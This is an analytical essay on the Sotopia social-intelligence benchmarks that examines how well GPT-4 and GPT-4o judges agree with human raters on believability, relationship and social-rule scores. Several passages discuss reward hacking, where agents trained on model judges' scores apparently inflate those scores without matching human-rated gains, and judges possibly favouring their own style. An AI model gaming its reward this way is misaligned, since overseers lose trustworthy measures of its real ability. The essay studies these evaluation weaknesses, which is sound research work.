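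GPT-4's REL scores correlate surprisingly well with the human ratings, given that the raters had their lowest kappa (0.161) on this dimension. Unreliable ratings limit how high a correlation can go. If we treat 0.161 as the reliability of one rater, the average of two raters has a reliability of 2 × 0.161 / (1 + 0.161), or 0.28. Even a perfectly consistent judge could then reach a correlation of only about 0.53 (the square root of 0.28), but GPT-4 reached 0.56. The difference is too small to prove anything, but it fits the suspicion that the raters ordered the episodes more consistently than their kappa suggests.

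Social rules show the reverse pattern, with high agreement between the human raters and a low correlation with GPT-4. This would be expected if most of the human agreement came from episodes with little or no rule-breaking. Kappa rises when two raters both give zero, but correlation depends on how the scores vary, and here most of the variation comes from episodes with violations.

Zhou and colleagues write that the correlations "drop significantly" for human players on every dimension except goal completion. This is wrong for social rules, where the correlation rises from 0.33 to 0.42. The evidence for a drop in believability and relationship is weak. The 42 episodes with human players can contain at most 62 human-played characters, since the researchers had collected only 20 conversations between two people. With a sample this small, a correlation of 0.27 is compatible with a true value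 from about 0.02 to 0.49. None of the three differences is clearly larger than chance would produce.

The study's correlations for human players are very imprecise, and they don't establish that GPT-4 was worse at judging people than at judging models on these three dimensions. This imprecision matters for any comparison of people with models, such as the one on Sotopia-hard, because the judge needs to treat the two alike.

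The researchers also tried Llama-2 as a judge, and it did much worse. Its correlation with human scores was 0.11 for relationship and 0.35 for believability, and they could not calculate one for social rules. They do not explain why, but a correlation is undefined when a judge gives every agent the same score, so Llama-2 may have found no violations.

### Agreement on the level of the scores

A correlation shows whether two raters put the agents in a similar order, but not whether they give similar scores. A judge that added three points to every human score would still have a correlation of 1 with the human scores. Comparing the average human and judge scores for each model shows whether the judge tends to score higher or lower than people do.

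| Dimension | Rater | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEL | GPT-4 as judge | 9.28 | 9.15 | 8.10 |
| BEL | Human raters | 7.63 | 6.80 | 4.28 |
| REL | GPT-4 as judge | 1.94 | 1.23 | 0.91 |
| REL | Human raters | 1.86 | 1.32 | 0.96 |
| SOC | GPT-4 as judge | −0.07 | −0.08 | −0.11 |
| SOC | Human raters | −0.36 | −0.59 | −0.67 |

The comparison is approximate because GPT-4's averages cover all episodes, including those with MPT-30b-chat as a partner, while the researchers left that model out of the human evaluation.

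Human raters and GPT-4 ranked the three models in the same order on all three dimensions, which is some support for using GPT-4 to rank them. Their average relationship (REL) scores were also nearly the same. The human raters often disagreed about a single episode, but such disagreements tend to cancel out over many episodes. REL may therefore be reasonable evidence about a model's average performance but poor evidence about any one conversation.

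As a judge, GPT-4 rated believability much higher than the human raters did. On an eleven-point scale, it gave Llama-2 8.10, while people gave it 4.28. Its scores for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 differed by only 0.13 points, compared with 0.83 points in the human ratings.

Human raters' average deductions on social rules were five to seven times as large as GPT-4's. On Sotopia-hard, GPT-4 found no violations when it judged its own conversations with people. Human raters gave the same performances an average of −0.38, and gave people who talked to other people a similar −0.45. GPT-4 may have been lenient towards its own style, or it may have missed milder rudeness in general. These figures alone don't show which.

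Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's scores for social rules and secrets were too optimistic. On the other dimensions, they note that its average score usually fell inside or close to the range between the lowest and highest human scores. But this test is easiest to pass where people disagree most. If one rater gives a performance 4 for believability and the other gives it 9, any model score from 4 to 9 is in range, whereas if both give it 0 for social rules, only a score of 0 is.

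The paper also reports that more than 74% of GPT-4's scores were within one standard deviation of the human scores, but it does not make clear which standard deviation this is. If it means the spread of the human scores, the figure is not very impressive. If those scores followed a bell curve, a judge that ignored the episodes and always gave the average human score would be within one standard deviation about 68% of the time.

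### More detailed score descriptions did not help

To see whether a clearer rubric would reduce disagreement, Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4 a description of what each part of the scale meant. For example, a relationship score from −5 to −3 meant a significant decline, with growing conflict, misunderstanding or detachment. They then recalculated the correlations between GPT-4's scores and human scores.

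| Dimension | Original instructions | Detailed descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| BEL | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| REL | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| SOC | 0.33 | −0.59 |

The researchers report that giving GPT-4 longer instructions made no significant difference and that the correlations became, if anything, slightly worse. This is a fair summary of most dimensions. The correlations for goal completion and knowledge did not change, and the one for financial benefits fell from 0.62 to 0.57. The summary is hard to accept for SOC, where the correlation went from weakly positive to fairly strongly negative, meaning that GPT-4 tended to give lower scores to agents that people rated higher.

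The researchers don't offer an explanation. GPT-4 may have treated larger deductions as better behaviour in some episodes, even though zero is the best score on this scale. Since most agents score close to zero, a few such mistakes could largely determine the correlation. The calculation or the printed figure could also be wrong.

The human raters used the original instructions, so a lower correlation could be partly due to GPT-4 now following a different rubric. That might explain the modest drop for believability, but it can't easily explain a reversal, because theft should still score lower than politeness under any sensible description of social rules.

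The result shows at least that the SOC score depended heavily on how the researchers worded the prompt. We would want to know why before trusting the scores from either version. REL was much more stable under the same change, which counts in its favour.

### Agreement after training

The 2023 study tested agents that had not been trained on Sotopia scores. Training agents on a judge's scores reinforces whatever behaviour the judge rates highly, so their scores can rise without any improvement in their social skills. This is called reward hacking.

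Wang and colleagues, who developed Sotopia-π, warned that model judges overestimated the abilities of agents trained for social interaction. Yu and colleagues later found a large overestimate when they applied the Sotopia-π method to a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4o scored the model's goal completion at 6.84, while human raters scored it at 5.41.

They compared it with two models trained by reinforcement learning. One was rewarded only for goal completion, and the other received the full Sotopia-RL reward, which also covers relationship and knowledge.

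| Training | GPT-4o as judge | Human raters | Gap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sotopia-π | 6.84 | 5.41 | 1.43 | 0.674 |
| Goal-only reward | 7.21 | 5.80 | 1.41 | 0.754 |
| Sotopia-RL | 7.81 | 5.89 | 1.92 | 0.866 |

The improvement from Sotopia-π to the goal-only reward looks genuine, because GPT-4o's ratings rose by 0.37 and human ratings by 0.39. From the goal-only reward to the full method, GPT-4o's ratings rose by 0.60 but human ratings rose by only 0.09, about 15% as much.

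In the earlier step, the human scores rose by as much as the judge's. This is evidence against the explanation that people use a narrower part of the scale, so that a 0.60-point rise from a judge would correspond to a smaller rise from them. The human raters could also have scored higher, since their averages were below 6 out of 10.

The correlation between GPT-4o's scores and the human raters' scores rose at each step, from 0.674 to 0.866, even though the gap between their scores was largest at the end. Both can happen because a general shift in the scores does not affect the correlation. For the final model, GPT-4o and the human raters agreed more about which conversations were more successful, but disagreed more about how successful the conversations were overall. A high correlation therefore does not by itself show that a judge's scores remain accurate after training.

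### Does agreement among five judges rule out reward hacking?

Yu and colleagues argue that their improvement is not reward hacking, which they define as an improvement that appears with only one partner model or one judge, or that doesn't carry over to people. So they had four more language models judge goal completion on Sotopia-hard.

| Rater | Goal-only reward | Sotopia-RL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
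| GPT-4o | 7.21 | 7.81 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 | 7.35 | 8.25 | 0.90 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.49 | 7.35 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7.05 | 7.75 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.49 | 8.05 | 0.56 |
| Human raters | 5.80 | 5.89 | 0.09 |

All five judges favored the full method, and the gain was larger under three of them than under GPT-4o. This is good evidence that the model had not merely learned a quirk of GPT-4o, which supplied the reward labels for training. If it had, the gain should have shrunk under Claude or DeepSeek.

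The researchers also tested the trained model with five different partner models. Goal completion improved with all five, by between 0.10 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 0.84 (Qwen2.5-72B). With Claude as partner, however, the overall score fell from 3.43 to 3.24. They add that the trained model did no worse on tests of toxic language and moral judgement, which is reassuring about safety but has little bearing on whether its goal scores are inflated.

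The weakness of the argument is that all five judges are language models. They learned from overlapping text, and developers trained many such models to prefer similar kinds of answers. If all five overrate agents that, for example, announce a happy agreement at the end of a conversation, a model that learns to do this will raise its scores from every judge. Five similar judges are therefore closer to one method used five times than to five independent methods. Their agreement can't rule out an error they share, so we still need a different kind of measure to check their scores.

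Human raters' scores showed a gain of 0.09, while the smallest gain from any model judge was 0.56, about six times as large. Yu and colleagues treat the human result as confirmation because the full method still scored highest. The gain is in the right direction, but they report no margin of error for it.

Their version of Sotopia-hard has 140 episodes (14 scenarios with 10 pairs of characters each). If people rated all of these for both models, and individual scores had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the models' average scores would be roughly 0.6 points. The true change in human ratings could then be anything from a loss of about 0.5 points to a gain of about 0.7.

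On those assumptions, the human ratings don't show whether the extra training improved the model or led to reward hacking. The model may have improved by nearly as much as the judges' scores suggest. But the human result is too weak to support the claim of "no reward hacking", and the five judges' scores can't make up for that weakness because the judges may share the same bias. A stronger test would have people read two conversations on the same task, one from each model, and choose the more successful one without knowing which model produced which. A direct comparison usually needs fewer ratings to detect a small difference.

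The five judges also differ in how highly they score the same model. GPT-4 gave the fully trained model 8.25 on goal completion and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave it 7.35. This difference of 0.90 is larger than the improvement from training in GPT-4o's scores, which was 0.60. The overall score for the same model ranged from 3.44 with Claude to 4.33 with GPT-4. It is therefore unsafe to compare scores from different papers unless they used the same judge.

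Yu and colleagues found similar agreement at the level of individual utterances. When they replaced GPT-4o with weaker models to estimate how much each utterance had contributed, the resulting reward labels still correlated above 0.7 with one another. They take this as a sign that the labelling doesn't depend on a particularly strong model. That seems right, but it doesn't show whether people would have credited the same utterances.

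These newer results do little to update the 2023 figures for believability, relationship and social rules, because GPT-4o was compared with human raters only on goal completion. GPT-4o may well be a better judge of all three than GPT-4 was, and current models may be better still. But goal completion already had the best agreement in 2023, so success there is weak evidence about the other dimensions.

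The lack of human ratings is most serious for relationship, because Sotopia-RL includes that score in its reward. On Sotopia-hard, GPT-4o gave the full method a relationship score of 3.41, compared with 2.49 for goal-only training. This gain was larger than the one in goal completion, but GPT-4's correlation with human raters was lower for relationship even before any model was trained on the score. Without human ratings of the same conversations, we can't tell how much of the gain people would notice.

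## What does the believability score measure?

Human raters and GPT-4 agreed only moderately on believability (BEL). One likely reason is the wording of the rubric, which requires raters to give a single score for both whether an agent behaved naturally and whether it stayed in character.

### Two qualities in one number

Zhou and colleagues call the two qualities naturalness and consistency. Raters judge naturalness by considering whether the agent is confused about its own identity, repeats its partner's words or actions for no reason, or is too polite for the situation. They judge consistency by comparing the agent's actions with the personality, values and other traits in its profile. GPT-4 had to write a separate analysis of each quality before choosing a score.

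The prompt contains no rule for combining the two analyses into one number. The only guidance is that a higher score means a more believable agent. For goal completion, by contrast, the prompt defines both ends of the scale, with 0 as minimal achievement and 10 as complete achievement.

Suppose William's profile in the camping episode describes an anxious, blunt man who acts on impulse. One agent plays him as a calm and charming friend who explains why he needs the blanket. The dialogue reads well but doesn't fit the profile. A second agent gets his character exactly right, snapping at Mia and grabbing the blanket at once, but it says that it is cold in four turns out of six and announces that it values security.

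A rater might give the fluent agent 9 for naturalness and 2 for consistency, and the awkward agent 4 and 8. Their believability scores then depend on how the rater combines the two ratings.

| Way of combining the parts | Fluent agent | Awkward agent |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| Naturalness counts double | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| The weaker part decides | 2.0 | 4.0 |

The rubric allows all three methods, so two raters could agree on everything they had read and still rank the agents in opposite orders. This may explain some of the disagreement among the human raters, and a separate score for each quality would show how much. Separate scores would take very little extra work because the judge already writes both analyses, but Zhou and colleagues report only the combined score.

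Consistency is also hard to judge from one short conversation, because most polite behaviour is compatible with most profiles. An agent that ignored its profile and was polite throughout might never clearly contradict it. A stricter test would be to show a rater the dialogue and several profiles, and ask which one the agent had received.

A character's profile and goal sometimes conflict. Zhou and colleagues matched characters to scenarios mainly by relationship, so a generous character can receive the goal of keeping the only blanket. The agent must then either act out of character by fighting for the blanket or fail at its goal by giving it away. If it acts selfishly, a rater has to decide whether the fault lies with the agent or with the goal it was assigned.

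### Four meanings of "believable"

People use the word "believable" for at least four different things, and the BEL rubric covers most of them without separating them.

An agent can be believable in four ways. Its text can be fluent, meaning grammatical and easy to follow. It can faithfully play the character in its profile. It can behave as real people do, including in how long it talks and how often it changes the subject. Finally, an observer can mistake it for a person.

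Fluency, faithfulness to a character, resemblance to ordinary human behaviour and being taken for a person don't always occur together. A well-written legal letter is fluent, but people don't usually talk to their friends that way. An actor who plays a robot well is faithful to the part without resembling ordinary human behaviour. A customer may mistake a scripted chatbot for a person because the exchange lasted only two lines.

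Zhou and colleagues define BEL as the extent to which raters perceive the behaviour as natural, realistic and in line with the character's profile, which covers the first three meanings. They expressly reject the fourth as an aim, writing that they do not intend to create agents indistinguishable from humans. They could easily have tested whether people can tell the models from humans, because neither the raters nor the human participants knew which characters were models, but the paper reports no guesses from either group.

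Fluency is at most a precondition for social competence in a written test. Someone who stammers or writes clumsily can still be very tactful. Staying faithful to a profile is mainly an acting skill. Being taken for a person is weak evidence of social competence, since rude people are easily recognized as human too.

Resemblance to human behaviour is more relevant to social intelligence, but only in part. People lose their tempers, forget what others told them and talk too much, so an agent that copied them closely would copy these faults too. The relevant part is fitting one's behaviour to the situation, such as by knowing that a close friend will find formal thanks a little cold. Of the three questions about naturalness, the one about excessive politeness comes closest to testing this. The one about needless repetition is also relevant, since repetition can be a sign that the agent isn't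 listening.

All three questions concern faults that were common in language models in 2023. People rarely forget who they are during a conversation, so the questions are better suited to detecting these faults in a model than to distinguishing a tactful person from a tactless one.

There is some evidence that BEL does detect breakdowns. With GPT-4 as judge, MPT-30b-chat, the weakest of the four original models, averaged 6.17, while GPT-4 itself averaged 9.28. Zhou and colleagues read the conversations and found that the low-scoring models, MPT and Llama-2, often visibly failed to stay in character, move the conversation forward or respond to their partners.

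### People and GPT-4 scored almost the same

On Sotopia-hard, Zhou and colleagues could compare GPT-4 with people playing the same kinds of characters.

| Player and partner | BEL from GPT-4 as judge | BEL from human raters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with a person | 9.25 | 8.48 |
| Person with GPT-4 | 9.15 | 8.53 |
| Person with a person | 9.10 | 8.43 |

The largest difference in either column is 0.15 points, and Zhou and colleagues mark none of the believability differences as statistically significant. But in the same conversations, the judge scored people higher on goal completion, at about 6 compared with 4.85 for GPT-4.

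GPT-4 also wrote longer turns than people did, averaging 45.5 words to their 16.8. Zhou and colleagues report that GPT-4 always rephrased what its partner had said before answering, whereas people typically answered directly. They attribute this to training on human feedback, which they think made the model "overly helpful".

One explanation is that both styles are believable. Some people are wordy, and paraphrasing a partner's point is a recognised technique called active listening, so a rater could reasonably decide that GPT-4 was doing it on purpose. The human players were also typing into a chat window, which encourages short messages, so their 16.8 words per turn may not be a good standard for how friends talk in a tent.

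But the score could also fail to capture a difference that matters. Rephrasing every remark is very close to the needless repetition that raters were supposed to look for, and an overly helpful manner is close to excessive politeness. The researchers noticed the pattern when they read the conversations, yet it didn't show up in the average BEL scores. GPT-4's bias toward its own style can't be the whole explanation, because the human raters also scored the two groups alike.

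The human raters may have grown used to the models' long, courteous style, since models wrote most of the dialogue they read. The raters also scored each episode separately. A reader may find nothing wrong with such an answer on its own, but would notice the difference if a human answer to the same remark were beside it.

Combining the two qualities could also have hidden a difference between GPT-4 and people. GPT-4 may have followed its profile more carefully while people sounded more natural, and these advantages could have cancelled out. The published averages can't rule this out.

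Human raters gave real people talking to each other a BEL score of 8.43. If BEL measured only resemblance to human behaviour, their score should be close to 10 almost by definition. The raters may have marked people down for neglecting their profiles, or they may have been reluctant to give full marks.

A model's score also seems to depend on the partner or the task. The human raters gave GPT-4 a believability score of 7.63 across its conversations with other models, but 8.48 when it talked to people on Sotopia-hard. This 0.85 difference is as large as the one between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in the main human ratings. Both the partners and the tasks differed, so the figures don't show which mattered more.

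To help decide between the explanations, researchers could shorten GPT-4's turns to the length of the human ones, remove the rephrasing, and ask new raters both to compare the edited and original versions and to score each separately. If the raters preferred the edited version but gave both the same BEL score, the score would be missing something people can recognise.

### Nearly every trained agent scores 9

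In *Sotopia-RL*, Yu and colleagues compared ten versions of the small model Qwen2.5-7B on Sotopia-hard, with GPT-4o as judge. One version was trained only to imitate conversations between copies of GPT-4o, and the others were trained further with various rewards. Their average believability scores ranged from 8.81 to 9.01, while their goal completion scores ranged from 5.61 to 7.81, a spread eleven times as wide.

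This is a ceiling effect, with the ceiling at 9 instead of 10. The judge gives whole numbers, so averages this close to 9 probably mean that it gave almost every performance a 9. Equal numbers of 8s and 10s would also average 9, but that is unlikely to have happened for one agent after another.

One of the ten agents was trained with believability as its only reward and scored 8.98, slightly below the 9.01 of the agent trained only by imitation. Yu and colleagues also used a reward model, which predicts how good a reply is, to choose the best of several candidate replies. Choosing by predicted believability gave a score of 9.01, the same as without selection.

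The way Yu and colleagues calculated the reward may explain why training on BEL achieved so little. For each utterance, they multiplied the score of the whole conversation by an estimate, from 0 to 1, of how much that utterance had contributed:

reward for an utterance = score of the conversation × contribution of the utterance

If nearly all the training conversations score 9 for believability, the first factor is almost constant. The reward can still differ between utterances within a conversation, but it carries almost no information about which conversations were more believable.

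When the researchers added believability to the reward for goals, relationships and knowledge, the believability score fell from 9.01 to 8.78, and other scores fell too. They suggest that believability has little to do with reaching goals and that including it interfered with the reward model. The scores would also be likely to fall if the added reward were mostly noise.

The ten agents may have been equally believable, since all started from the same model and nine built on training to imitate the same kind of dialogue or on closely related methods. But their behaviour differed a good deal. The imitation-trained agent averaged 37 words per utterance and the full Sotopia-RL agent averaged 77, yet both scored 9.01. An agent that says about twice as much per turn may still be believable, but one would expect the difference to have some effect on a score for natural behaviour.

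The 2023 human ratings are another reason to doubt the judge. The three models' averages ranged from 4.28 to 7.63, a spread nearly three times as wide as in the GPT-4 judge's scores. The newer agents are probably more alike than those models were, but Yu and colleagues report no human BEL ratings that would show how much more.

Some later work gives believability less attention. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (Wang, Chong and colleagues, 2026) still uses Sotopia-hard with GPT-4o as judge, but its main results list only goal completion and the overall score. It handles repetition with a separate reward, which falls as an agent's reply shares more two-word sequences with the agent's previous one. This measure is deterministic and has no fixed ceiling at 9, but it misses paraphrases, so it would probably not detect GPT-4's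 tendency to restate its partner's remarks.

### Believability over forty episodes

A single conversation may be too short to expose an inconsistent character. *LIFELONG-SOTOPIA* (Goel and Zhu, 2025) therefore put pairs of characters through 40 consecutive episodes. It kept the original characters and relationships, used GPT-4 to write new scenarios, and gave each agent a memory of everything the pair had already done. The agents were GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5 and Llama-3.1. People also played the same sequences of episodes with a language model as partner.

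An agent's memory was either the full record of every earlier episode, including the agent's goals at the time, or a 200- to 300-word summary of each one. The summaries covered what happened, which negotiating tactics had worked and what the agent had learned about its partner.

GPT-4 was again the judge, and at first it gave high BEL scores to conversations that Goel and Zhu found plainly unconvincing. The errors were mostly in later episodes, when the agents had long histories to deal with. So the researchers added a checklist of eight requirements:

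- The agent does not keep repeating the same sentence or sentiment.
- It stays true to its own character.
- It pursues its own goals.
- It leaves soon after achieving them.
- It does not recite its goals word for word.
- It does not stall.
- It responds to what its partner says.
- It opens with something relevant to the current scene.

Each failure costs five points, and the score can't fall below zero:

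BEL = max(original score − 5 × number of failures, 0)

An agent that would have scored 9 gets 4 after one failure and 0 after two. This moves scores away from the ceiling, but it makes them depend heavily on each yes-or-no decision by the judge.

To check those decisions, Goel and Zhu had a person review 50 passes and 50 failures for each requirement. Their figures add up to 72 of 400 failures (18%) and 57 of 400 passes (14%) that the reviewer rejected. On the requirement for the episode's opening, the reviewer rejected 17 of the 50 failures, so about a third of those five-point deductions would have been mistakes.

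The prompt for the fourth requirement also contradicts itself. It defines 1 as a pass and 0 as a failure, but instructs the judge to give a 1 to an agent that keeps talking for several turns after reaching its goal. The reviewer rejected 14 of the 50 passes on this requirement, as one would expect if the contradiction sometimes misled GPT-4.

It is also doubtful whether leaving promptly makes an agent more believable. Friends who have agreed on a film usually keep chatting, and someone who left as soon as they got the film they wanted would seem odd. Yu and colleagues' full Sotopia-RL agent averaged 19.6 turns, close to the original limit of 20, which they treat as a good sign and describe as sustained interaction. An agent could lose five points for the same behaviour in Lifelong-Sotopia.

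When the agents had full records as memory, believability scores declined over the chain of episodes for all three models. GPT-4o's score fell the most, with a steep drop in the first few episodes. The agents mixed up past and present scenes, and sometimes confused their own identity or goals with their partner's. People kept excellent scores throughout.

With summaries, GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5 stayed close to a perfect score for the whole chain, and only Llama-3.1 still declined, though much less than before. GPT-4o had been the least believable agent with the other kind of memory, but with summaries it was among the most believable. The decline seems to have come mostly from difficulty handling a long, cluttered record, which is a technical limitation more than a lack of social skill. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may handle such records better.

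Goel and Zhu then wrote five harder scenarios that required agents to use what they had learned earlier. In one, a character who had once helped a friend with a trivia question now needed an answer from that friend. Agents with summaries had average believability scores ranging from 8.0 (Llama-3.1) to 9.1 (GPT-4o). GPT-4o without memory scored 8.1, slightly above Llama-3.1 with a summary.

The range of 1.1 points is much wider than the 0.20 among the ten Sotopia-RL agents, so believability scores do differ more between agents in Lifelong-Sotopia. But its agents were different models instead of versions of one model, and the new checklist could have widened the range even in a single episode. The decline within a chain is better evidence that a longer test is useful, because the scoring stayed the same from the first episode to the last.

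To separate the two effects, researchers could score the first and last episodes of each chain with and without the checklist. If agents already differed in the first episode when scored with the checklist, better scoring alone would recover much of what BEL misses. If agents differed only in the last episode, a single Sotopia conversation would be too short to test consistency under any rubric. Researchers would also need ratings from people who did not use the checklist, because scores from Llama-3.1, the other judge that Goel and Zhu tried, barely distinguished good performances from bad ones.

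## What does the relationship score measure?

Believability hardly varied among the agents that Yu and colleagues trained, but the relationship score (REL) did. On Sotopia-hard, their ten versions of Qwen2.5-7B had average REL scores from 1.82 to 3.61, and the agent trained with REL as its only reward scored highest. Training can clearly raise the score, but it is less clear what a higher score means, because the rubric does not specify what the relationship should be compared with or how long an improvement has to last.

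### One number for a change

The judge has to describe the relationship before the episode, explain how it changed, and consider whether the interaction helped to "preserve or enhance" it. The judge also has to consider any effect on status or reputation, then combine all of this into one number. Zhou and colleagues reserve zero for an episode that affected neither the relationship nor the agent's standing.

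REL therefore measures how much a relationship changes, not how good it is. A couple happily married for thirty years who plan a weekend together without any fuss should score 0. Two strangers who enjoy a chat at a bus stop might score 2, although their relationship is no better than the couple's and their social skills may be no better either.

The word "preserve" makes the instructions ambiguous, because preserving a relationship means keeping it as it was. One rater may give the couple 0 because nothing changed, while another gives them 2 for looking after their marriage, and both could cite the instructions.

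Some conversations are almost bound to harm a relationship. Suppose a man has to tell his sister that he crashed her car. If he admits it at once and offers to pay, she may be cross for a week, which a rater might score as −1. If he blames her brakes, the score might be −4. The −1 counts as harm under the rubric, though it may be the best result anyone could have achieved.

Raters also know little about what a relationship was like before the episode. GPT-4 wrote a background story for each pair of acquainted characters, but Zhou and colleagues did not use these stories in their experiments. Raters had only the two profiles and a category, such as friends or family. "Friends" covers both people who met last month and people who have known each other since school, and the same favour could change those friendships by different amounts. Raters have to guess even more about reputation, since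 an episode has only two characters and usually no onlookers.

A simple improvement would be to rate closeness twice on the same scale, before and after the episode. The married couple might get 9 and 9, and the strangers 0 and 2. Readers could then see how much closeness changed and how much it could have changed. Status and reputation could have a separate score.

### A relationship belongs to two people

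Sotopia-Eval gives each agent its own REL score, although the relationship depends on both agents. If William offers to share the blanket and Mia insults him, the friendship may suffer through no fault of his. Zhou and colleagues found that weak partners lowered the scores of strong models, but they showed this for the overall score rather than REL specifically.

Xuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Veil*, provide more direct evidence about REL. They adapted Sotopia scenarios and had GPT-4o-mini play one character in a way that made communication difficult. In each episode, it either spoke vaguely, used an indirect cultural style (such as saying "We'll think about it" to mean no), or was so emotional that it conveyed little information. GPT-4o scored the other agent, which had its normal instructions. There were 180 episodes for each kind of difficulty and another 180 with a normal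 partner for comparison.

| Agent scored | Normal partner | Vague partner | Culturally mismatched partner | Emotional partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.41 | 1.91 | 1.95 | 1.61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.17 | 1.91 | 2.04 | 1.57 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.12 | 2.03 | 2.04 | 1.72 |
| Mistral-8B | 2.84 | 1.56 | 2.28 | 1.39 |

With normal partners, the best and worst models' scores differed by 0.57 points. An emotional partner lowered every model's score by 1.40 to 1.80 points, so the partner's style affected the score at least twice as much as the choice of model did.

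Some of this drop may reflect the agents' limited social skill, since a more skilful agent would presumably have been better at calming an upset partner and lost less. But the agents' scores fell by about half even though their own instructions had not changed, so a REL score is hard to interpret without knowing who the partner was.

The psychologist David Kenny developed statistical models for this kind of problem, which also arises in research on couples. In his actor-partner model, a person's outcome depends partly on their own qualities and partly on their partner's. A related model of his adds a term for how two particular people get on. Applied to REL, it would look like this:

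REL of agent i with partner j = overall average + effect of i + effect of j + effect of the pairing + error

Only the effect of i can be credited to the agent. Suppose Anna's conversations score 3 with friendly partners and 1 with hostile ones, while Ben's score 2 and 0. Anna scores one point higher than Ben with either kind of partner, and having a friendly partner adds two points for each of them. If a study gave Anna only friendly partners and Ben only hostile ones, their scores would differ by three points.

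To estimate these effects, researchers need each agent to meet the same range of partners, and each pair to talk several times so that one bad conversation doesn't look like a bad match. The 2023 study largely meets these conditions because it paired the four models in every combination on the same tasks. The gap between GPT-4's average REL of 1.94 and MPT-30b-chat's 0.58 is therefore reasonable evidence that the agents differ.

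Yu and colleagues' REL scores all come from conversations with one partner, the version of Qwen2.5-7B trained only by imitation. Differences between their agents are still informative because all of them faced this partner. But the top score of 3.61 might have been much lower with a more difficult partner.

### Recent scores are far above the original anchors

Zhou and colleagues gave human raters examples of the highest and lowest scores. A 5 means a change such as strangers becoming best friends, and a −5 means the relationship is over and the two will never speak again. One sample rating gives a 5 because the characters reached a mutual agreement, but the comment beside it calls this a bad rating and recommends 0 or 1.

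Recent averages are much higher than these anchors would lead one to expect.

| Agent and partner | Judge | All tasks | Sotopia-hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the four 2023 models | GPT-4 | 1.94 | not applicable |
| GPT-4 with people | GPT-4 | not applicable | 0.70 |
| People with people | GPT-4 | not applicable | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini with another copy | GPT-4o | 3.41 | 2.53 |
| Imitation-trained Qwen2.5-7B with another copy | GPT-4o | 3.08 | 2.49 |
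| Relationship-trained Qwen2.5-7B with the imitation-trained one | GPT-4o | 3.95 | 3.61 |

Taken literally, an average of 3.95 means a typical conversation took the characters most of the way from strangers to best friends in about 20 turns. A few exceptional conversations can't explain that average. No score can exceed 5, so nearly three-quarters of the conversations must have scored 2 or more, which is above the anchor for reaching an agreement.

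The imitation-trained and relationship-trained agents had the same judge and the same partner, so the increase in REL from 3.08 to 3.95 probably comes from a difference in how the agents behaved. Without human ratings of REL, it is unknown whether people would feel closer to the relationship-trained agent.

But the imitation-trained agent already scored 2.49 on Sotopia-hard, three times the average for people talking to each other in 2023. A small model probably doesn't improve relationships three times as much as people do. The agents, partners, judges and exact set of hard tasks all changed between the two studies, so the averages alone don't show what caused the increase.

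There is some evidence against the explanation that GPT-4o is a more lenient judge than GPT-4. The version of GPT-4 that judged the 2023 study gave Yu and colleagues' fully trained agent a higher overall score (4.33) than GPT-4o did (3.80). The comparison has no separate figures for REL, so GPT-4o could still be more lenient when scoring relationships.

Xuan and colleagues' results give a stronger reason to doubt GPT-4o's use of the scale. They also had GPT-4o rate mutual understanding from 1 (complete misalignment) to 5. On the hard scenarios with a vague partner, Mistral-8B averaged 1.00, so practically every conversation must have received the lowest rating. Its average REL in the same condition was 1.32. GPT-4o's ratings therefore imply that the characters completely failed to understand each other, yet their relationship improved on average.

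This is possible, since two tourists without a common language can part on good terms. But for an average over many conversations, a more likely explanation is that GPT-4o awards a point or two for politeness alone. A score of 1 or 2 would then mean that little had happened.

The way researchers use the scale also seems to have changed. Yu and colleagues showed their human raters a worked example in which two good friends, Donovan and Noah, disagree about which film to watch. They settle on a comedy after Donovan offers to buy Noah a bubble tea. Donovan gets 3 for relationship in the example, although the 2023 anchor would suggest 0 or 1 for such an agreement.

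GPT-4 scored episodes without the anchors in 2023, and its average REL scores still nearly matched the human ones, so missing anchors can't fully explain the higher scores. Researchers could test this further by having GPT-4o score the 222 episodes that people rated in 2023, once with the anchors and once without. If its averages without the anchors were still close to the human ones, the newer agents would account for more of the higher scores.

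### Three ways to sell a car

The judge's instructions for financial benefits mention both short-term and long-term gains, but the instructions for REL don't mention time. This matters when a conversation is pleasant only because one person has misled the other.

Suppose a woman is selling her car to a stranger and asks $3,000. She knows from her private instructions that the gearbox is failing. She could tell the buyer, who would be disappointed, haggle for a while and pay $2,200. She could assure him that the car runs beautifully, and he would pay the full $3,000 and thank her warmly. Or she could tell him about the gearbox and then accept his opening offer of $500 to keep him happy.

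The scores in this table are illustrations of how a rater might apply the rubric.

| Seller's choice | Warmth at the end | Is the buyer's trust justified? | A month later | Plausible REL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discloses the fault and haggles | Modest | Yes | He would buy from her again | 0 to 1 |
| Hides the fault | High | No | The gearbox fails and he wants his money back | 2, or below zero |
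| Discloses the fault and gives up the price | High | Yes | He remembers her fondly, or expects the same again | 2 to 3 |

If the judge considers only how the conversation ended, the honest seller who haggles may get the lowest score of the three, even though she has given the buyer good reason to trust her. The seller who gives in may get the highest. The money she loses belongs under goal completion and financial benefits, so REL alone would make her look like the most capable seller.

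Hiding the fault is the hardest case to score. The buyer hasn't detected the lie, but the judge knows about it from the seller's private instructions. A rater who scores the relationship as the buyer experiences it will give a positive number. Another may reason that the lie has already damaged the relationship, even though the buyer doesn't know it yet. The rubric doesn't settle which of them is right. A judge may also deduct points for the lie under social rules, but that wouldn't change the REL score.

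### Do judges reward agreeableness?

The agent trained only on REL could have raised its REL score by conceding whatever its partner wanted, but it doesn't seem to have done so. Frequent concessions should have lowered its goal completion and financial scores. On Sotopia-hard, however, its goal completion was 7.24, compared with 6.76 for the imitation-trained agent, and their financial scores were almost the same (0.59 and 0.56 respectively).

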